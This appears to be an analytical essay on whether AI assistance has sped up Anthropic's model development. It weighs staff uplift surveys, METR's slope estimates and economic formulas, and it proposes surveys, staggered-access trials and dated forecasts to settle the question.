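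Anthropic also cited early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, which had proved overstated when the company checked them. But those claims were about work people did with the model after it was built, so they are evidence about what it might add to later models, not about how much older models helped to build it.

Another argument was that the slope measures past progress, so a bend that AI had caused would be evidence only about the models before Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied in the Redwood Research post that a stronger model should then cause a larger acceleration. His reply is convincing as long as researchers find the new model at least as useful as the old ones, which Anthropic's staff clearly did. The main complication, as Cotra notes, is that if staff numbers keep growing at the old rate, AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain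 a faster pace. A stronger model could therefore help more than its predecessor without speeding progress up any further.

Besides its estimate that a 4× uplift fell far short of doubling progress, Anthropic relied on its judgement that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its senior researchers. It thought such a model was unlikely to speed up progress dramatically, because so much talent and compute were already going into better models. METR had criticised the company's February Risk Report for missing the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. That criticism looks stronger now, since METR found in October that most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant.

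### Later measurements

Over the rest of 2026, Anthropic gradually came closer to reporting a doubling. Its August Risk Report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than 2×. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2×. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2×. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

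In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5× in that card. The estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7×.

METR's own investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held about 15 interviews. They worked from records and did not try the unreleased models. But according to The Indian Express, they had the scores of three models that were unavailable outside Anthropic and had finished training between July and October.

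| Version of the analysis | Slope since October 2025, relative to the earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4× |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Test results are good evidence of which of two models is better, but the point gap between them depends on how far apart the tests are on the scale. If an analyst assumes that the hardest tasks vary more in difficulty, recent models gain more points and the later slope gets steeper.

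Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4×. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, in which case the 1.9× overstates Anthropic's speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4× could be a poor measure of Anthropic's progress.

The unreleased models matter most for judging the shape of the trend. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed. After a single jump, later models should fall on a line parallel to the old one. With the newer models included, METR found a lasting change in slope more plausible.

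Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them. Their conclusion covered only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the progress it has measured across the industry since 2024. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check, because tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error.

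### When a flat trend hides AI's contribution

Anthropic treats a flat trend on its index as good evidence that AI isn't speeding up its progress. This reasoning fails if progress would otherwise have slowed down.

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 14 points a year. The remaining problems get harder, and without AI the pace would fall to 10 points a year. AI makes progress 1.4 times as fast, so the models keep gaining 14 points. The slope ratio is 1, although the company would lose more than a quarter of its progress if it stopped using AI.

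A hidden slowdown of this kind is most likely when growth in staff or compute slows. Before AI helped much, that growth was enough to keep progress steady while ideas got harder to find. If it continues, there is no particular reason to expect a slowdown. But if a company runs short of chips or hires more slowly, steady progress is much weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research.

The test can also miss a small acceleration because the scores are noisy. In February, Amodei put the total speed-up from AI at 15–20%. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, this would add only 1.0 to 1.4 points over six months. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old trend, and Anthropic considered that within the error bars.

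METR's baseline may also include some speedup from AI. It covers both mid-2024, for which Anthropic's staff recalled a 20% productivity gain from AI, and mid-2025, when they reported a 50% gain. If AI was already speeding up progress a little in that period, a comparison with the baseline understates AI's total effect.

Anthropic's rule is therefore a reasonable way to rule out a sustained doubling while staff and compute keep growing as before, but it can't show that AI is making no difference.

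### When a faster trend has other causes

Progress has nearly doubled in pace before, at a time when AI could do little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and it has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since then. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI's help is very unlikely to explain a change that large, because staff were gaining perhaps 20% from it at the time.

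The 2024 acceleration shows that a new training method can speed up measured progress by itself. Growth in compute does so only if the growth itself gets faster. Training compute that triples every year adds about 7 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is part of the ordinary trend. If it began growing sixfold a year, it would add another 4.5 points a year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Experiment compute, spending on data, and staff remain possible causes, since all three may have grown faster than before. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger than it was.

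80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against one-time causes, because a company that hires 500 researchers in a month gets a burst of faster progress that fades as they work through the easier ideas. It is weaker against causes that keep growing, such as several years of faster hiring. METR had Anthropic's headcount data and could have checked this, but readers of the public version can't.

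METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1× to 1.9×, AI alone would have made progress about 1.72 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that a doubling be substantially attributable to AI.

Some evidence suggests how AI could have had this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more. But the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on AI's share either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced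 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### The delay between a model's use and its effect

When a model helps researchers, that help raises the index only after they have used the model to find improvements, tested those improvements at larger scale and trained a new model with them.

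Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published its card for Opus 4.7 less than eight weeks later. Most of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably finished before Mythos Preview could have contributed much, so Opus 4.7's closeness to the old trend is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up research. The three unreleased models that finished training from July onwards are a much better test.

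Because of the delay, reports of uplift can be used as forecasts. If the gain staff reported in March was real and large, progress should have sped up in the second half of 2026. The unreleased models fit this prediction, but they would also fit it if hiring or a new training method had caused the speed-up. Mythos Preview can't have been a cause that began in late 2025, which is one reason to take seriously METR's distinction between the start of the acceleration and its continuation.

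The delay also affects which survey to compare with the measured pace. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about 2–3 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work 4–9 times as fast, if labour and experiment compute matter equally. She raises this to perhaps 10× because ideas have been getting harder to find. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12× that staff reported in October, but stresses how uncertain it is.

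However, the staff who reported 12× were using Anthropic's most capable internal model, which was too new to have contributed much to the models METR measured. Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 contributed more, and staff had reported about 4× and 6× for them. Both figures are below Cotra's estimate, so the staff reports match it less closely than they first appear to.

The result also depends on how heavily research relies on labour. If AI made overall progress 1.72 times as fast, Greenblatt's formulas give an uplift of about 3.8× with his usual labour exponent of 0.55, and about 11.5× with an exponent of 0.3. The measured acceleration therefore fits a wide range of uplifts, but it is hard to reconcile with the lowest outside estimate for Mythos Preview, 1.55×, unless later models helped much more or AI's share of the speed-up is well below 80%.

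The same test applies to the October poll. If 12× was the true uplift, the same formulas with an exponent of 0.55 predict that Anthropic's progress in 2027 will be about three times as fast as it would be without AI. If progress stays at about twice the old pace, staff overestimated their gain, research depends less on labour than the formula assumes, or new ideas became harder to find, which offset the rest of the gain.

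Changes in Anthropic's schedule will make the 2027 figures harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the next model's training would start at least six weeks later than planned. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If Anthropic's index rises at double the old trend, it gains about 3 points in six weeks and about 1 point in 14 days. These decisions could therefore account for all of a modest slowdown in early 2027.

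Release dates can also distort the trend. According to the same post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. On the old trend, dating a model four months late has the same effect as lowering its score by 4.5 points. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them, so decisions about public release don't change the measured pace.

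## Evidence that would settle the question

How far a report of 4× should change someone's mind depends partly on how likely staff would be to report 4× if the true figure were lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance that AI has made a company's staff 4× as productive and a 90% chance that the true figure is 1.5×. The chance that staff report 4× is 0.6 if the true figure is 4×, and still 0.3 if it is 1.5×, because people who are enthusiastic about a tool tend to overrate it. The report is twice as likely in the first case, so it doubles the odds of a true 4× from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

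That change is real but small. A second poll of the same people would add little, because the same enthusiasm would affect both. If a better survey with careful questions cut the chance of a mistaken 4× from 0.3 to 0.05, the same answer would move the odds from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of about 57%. Combining tests that go wrong for different reasons also helps. Three unrelated tests that each favoured 4× by 3:1 would move the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, or 75%.

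Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, calls the size of the uplift a "particularly tractable empirical crux". If it were much higher than he expects, he would shorten his AI timelines. He guesses that if it were much lower, some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs.

### Better surveys

Some of Greenblatt's requests would take a company almost no effort. He wants it to publish the exact poll question, how long people spent on it and whether the company believes the answer. If the company thinks a poll mostly reflects employees' mood, he wants it to say so. He would also like precise estimates from named leaders, such as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

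Greenblatt and METR disagree somewhat about whom to ask. Greenblatt prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they are an unrepresentative sample. METR recommends managers and productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth to a team. A manager sees the whole team's finished work and the hours that colleagues lose to reviewing code. But a manager who has to justify a large AI bill has a reason to give a high estimate, so it would be best to ask both groups and publish both sets of answers.

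Both call for questions about the value of people's work. Besides its question about months of work, METR's survey asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should say they would have produced about half the value, but the answers about months and fractions didn't match well. Questions about value are therefore hard to answer, and a company should test the wording on a few people before relying on it.

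METR also wants to question the same people again over time. In spring 2026 its median respondent expected AI to raise the value of their work 2.5× by March 2027. If they then report 1.5×, they predicted their own productivity poorly, and their other estimates deserve less trust. A report of 2.5× would show that their estimates are at least consistent.

An outside body could ask staff at every laboratory the same questions, as Greenblatt suggests. Nobody can currently compare Anthropic's 12× with the 1.7× implied by OpenAI's question about headcount, because the questions are so different. Staff might also be franker with an outside body than with their employer. Such a survey would be affordable. METR paid most of its respondents, at an average of $200 each, and at that rate a survey of 500 researchers would cost $100,000.

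Even a good survey can overstate or understate productivity gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers may leave out gains on tasks they no longer consider part of their job because AI has taken them over completely. People also get used to their tools and come to expect more before they call something a boost.

### Trials inside a company

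A trial that randomly decides which staff work with the model can estimate its effect on productivity better than a survey, which can't measure how much the same staff would have done that week without it.

The least disruptive version is staggered access. Suppose a company puts 40 research teams in random order and gives a new model to the next ten every three weeks. For nine weeks, some teams have the model while similar teams are still waiting. Anything that affects the whole company, such as a new batch of chips, affects both groups. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would not produce this comparison because everyone waits together, but the company could produce it by releasing the model to half of the teams after 14 days and to the rest after 28.

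The drawback is that, with four groups, the average team gets the new model four and a half weeks late, which a company racing its competitors may think too long. But the waiting teams keep their old model, so nobody has to work without AI. The trial therefore measures only the gain from one model to the next. A company that wanted the total gain would have to run the trial for each new model and multiply the results. For example, three successive gains of 1.3× make 2.2×.

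The comparison would understate the gain if a team with the new model improved a tool that the waiting teams also use, and overstate it if that team slowed the waiting teams by sending shared reviewers too much code. Nine weeks is also short for research, so the company would have to count things like completed experiments, which can increase without anyone learning more. To check for this, it could ask senior researchers to rate each team's finished work without telling them which teams had the model. Because the 40 teams differ widely, the comparison could easily miss a gain of 10%, although it should detect a doubling.

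The more drastic version is to pay people to give up AI. METR asked its respondents about this only hypothetically, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Taken at face value, this answer implies that a month without AI is worth 71% of a month with it, an uplift of about 1.4×. METR considers this evidence weak. It relied on an AI model's estimates of what people earned, some respondents offered more than their entire wage, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

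For a future survey, METR suggests actually taking away people's AI access for a month with some probability. A standard method is to ask each person for the smallest payment they would accept, then draw an amount at random. If the amount is at least as large as their answer, they receive it and lose access. Their answer determines whether the exchange happens but not how much they get, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A company could also make this offer to team leaders, because they bear more of the loss than an individual employee does. The payment would go into the project's budget.

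Those who gave up AI could then be compared with those who kept it, but the comparison could mislead. The people who gain most from AI will name the highest prices, so they will rarely give it up. Some of those who do give it up may put off work that suits AI until the month is over, which would make the loss look smaller than if AI were gone for good. Some will also be out of practice at working without AI, which would make the loss look larger.

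METR has considered other ways to fix its follow-up trial, which failed largely because developers avoided working without AI. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to comply. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from holding back tasks, but the keenest AI users would be even less willing to join, and METR would need more participants for the same precision. These trials also get more expensive as models improve. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without.

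### The cost of a fixed research result

Faster work by staff does not necessarily mean faster research. A direct test is to choose a research result in advance and record how much staff time, AI use and experiment compute it takes to reach it.

METR (2026) did part of this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had AI agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. It calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent.

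After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise, since they vanished when METR retested the models' final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. But at METR's rounded figure of $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon means that an agent working alone matches people only up to an improvement of about 1.2%.

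We can learn little from this about people who use AI as an assistant, and most of the acceleration at Anthropic seems to have come from that use. METR thinks that an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be very informative, though hard to organise. Suppose both groups had to make the same code 5% faster, with the results below. The hours in the first column follow from METR's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

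| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time at $150 an hour | 80 hours, $12,000 | 20 hours, $3,000 |
| AI use | $0 | $2,000 |
| Experiment compute | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $19,000 |

Everyone in the second group could truthfully report an uplift of 4× while the company paid almost as much as before for the same result. The company might still get the result sooner, so it should also record calendar time.

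The result of a contest depends heavily on the problem chosen. If the starting code is old, an AI model may have seen later solutions during training. With newer code, earlier models may already have found the improvements that AI is good at finding. Changes to NanoGPT are also quick to check because a training run takes less than two minutes, whereas verifying a change to how a company trains its largest models may cost millions of dollars. A contest also sets the goal in advance, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on.

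### Varying labour and compute separately

Much of the disagreement about a 4× uplift is about the elasticity of progress to labour, which researchers have so far had to infer from spending, a few companies' yearly figures or intuition. A company could measure it with four groups of comparable teams that all have the same AI tools. The first group works as usual. The second gets four times as long but no extra compute, the third gets four times the compute in the usual time, and the fourth gets both.

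Extra time is a stand-in for faster staff. A team that has four weeks to use one week's worth of compute is in roughly the same position as a team that works four times as fast for a week. The standard formulas, with a labour weight of 0.55 in the third row, make these predictions for output relative to the first group:

| Assumption | 4× the time | 4× the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | 2.14× | 1.87× | 4× |
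| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | 1.52× | 2.64× | 4× |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 1.70× | 1.51× | 4× |
| Fixed proportions, neither input in surplus | 1× | 1× | 4× |

The last column helps to separate a low labour exponent from poor substitution. In the first two rows, the separate gains multiply to give the joint gain (2.14 × 1.87 = 4). In the third row they multiply to only 2.6, which suggests that each input is worth more when there is more of the other. This check still works if research has diminishing returns and the joint gain is less than 4×.

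The trial would be expensive. If a team's usual compute cost $100,000 and each group had ten teams, the compute would come to $10 million, though most of it would go on research that the company wanted anyway. Late chip deliveries offer a cheaper but rougher test. They leave a company with the same staff but less compute than it planned, and it can check how much its research slows down.

The trial has two serious weaknesses. First, extra time overstates what faster staff could do, because an experiment that takes three days to run uses up much more of a one-week project than of a four-week one. Second, no ordinary team's budget covers experiments close to the size of the largest models, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. The trial could therefore show that labour replaces compute well in small experiments but leave open whether it does so at that size.

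### Predictions with dates

The feedback loop is harder to test, because a company can't repeat the same period of research with and without AI. Forecasters can instead put on record what each estimate of uplift implies about the next models before anyone has seen them.

METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, according to the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). METR found that this was 1.9 times the earlier pace, so the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. By Greenblatt's formulas with his usual exponents, a true uplift of 1.55× would raise that earlier pace to about 18 points a year, 4× would raise it to 26, and 12× would raise it to 44. Anyone making such a forecast also has to state in advance how fast they expect staff and compute to grow, or they can explain away any result.

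A few months of data won't be enough. dprkay found that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits METR's data quite well. That slope would be about 25 points a year, so after six months it would differ from METR's trend by only about 2 points. That difference is close to the 1.6 to 1.7 points between two unreleased models on the chart and the public models that dprkay takes to be versions of them.

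Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of the research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend implied. The forecasts were not about OpenAI's internal work, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that they failed. But it is evidence against the expectation that benchmark trends would carry over to real research. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published data detailed enough for the same check.

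OpenAI has also released a measure that depends on neither benchmarks nor surveys. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular uses, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a set of OpenAI's own code, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

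Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once.

If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has worked through its backlog. If AI is increasingly responsible, the fall should continue or get steeper. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

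Loss is also a flawed measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that changes in how a model splits text into pieces can shift the score. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so the curve may flatten while models keep improving. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve. With data from two companies, outsiders can at least check whether a change in pace happened at only one of them.

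### Company records and outside access

Every one of these tests works better alongside ordinary records of what went into the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, several of which a company could calculate from data it already has. These five bear most directly on speed:

| Metric | What would suggest that AI is doing more | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
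| Researchers' time, tracked by software | People spend less time on experiments and code, and more on directing AI | The software misses thinking done away from a screen |
| Distribution of compute | More chips run the company's own AI models for internal work | Heavy use isn't the same as useful work |
| Compute's share of research spending | The share rises | Bigger training runs raise it too |
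| Number of researchers, by team | Fewer people do the same work | AI may make each person more valuable, so the company hires more |
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | It falls faster each year | The fall could come from better data or people's ideas |

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that neither company has said what values would make it impose limits. They propose a different test, in which the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to independent auditors without AI's help. If nobody could, work on it would stop. The audits are meant to improve safety, but they could also show whether a team's speed depends on skipping work that someone will have to do later.

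Some of the necessary records are too sensitive to publish, but since September 2026 the leading companies have promised to let outsiders see more of them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving access similar to an employee's in October, and the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

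METR's investigation of research speed, which began in August, gives an idea of what such access can include: measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each area of training, test results for internal models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones. These are most of the records needed to separate AI's effect from the effects of hiring and chips. But METR says in a German reprint of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the redactions force the public to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

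OpenAI's arrangements are less useful for this question. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code and training data, but that the first assessments are about alignment and safeguards, not the speed of research. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule would seriously handicap a study of uplift, because much of the evidence comes from interviews.

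Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. The recommendation is about safety claims, but the method suits productivity claims just as well. An evaluator could say in advance which records would refute the claim that AI makes overall progress at least 1.5 times as fast, and then check them. The evaluator could publish the results as ratios, such as how much faster the staff grew than before, without revealing how many people work on what.

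All of this access is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies keep considerable control over what evaluators examine and what they can publish. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already had a business partnership with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

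### What each hypothesis predicts

Three hypotheses cover most of the disagreement. AI may have given staff a small productivity gain of about 1.5×. It may have given them a large gain of about 4×, but scarce compute keeps most of that gain from speeding up research (a labour exponent of 0.3). Or the gain may be large, speed up research more (an exponent of 0.55 or higher), and grow with each model.

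If either of the first two hypotheses is right, AI alone can't explain why Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled. Other causes such as hiring must have contributed a good deal, and the pace should fall back when they fade. It is hard to distinguish these two hypotheses using the index, because they predict annual gains only about 2 points apart, but careful surveys and records of staff time can distinguish them. The trial with extra time matters most for distinguishing the second hypothesis from the third.

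| Test | Small gain | Large gain, limited by compute | Large and compounding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside survey of staff and managers about value | About 1.5× | About 4× | About 4×, and clearly higher with each new model |
| Staggered access to the next model | Little difference between teams | More code and ideas, but few extra results | More results from the same compute |
| Cost of a fixed research result | Staff hours fall by a third | Staff hours fall by three-quarters, but compute hardly falls | Hours and compute both fall, and fall again with the next model |
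| Four times the staff time with the same compute | Doesn't depend on the size of the gain | About 1.5× the output | At least 2.1× the output |
| Anthropic's index once other causes fade, compared with 15 points a year before | About 18 points a year | About 20 points a year | At least 26 points a year, and rising |
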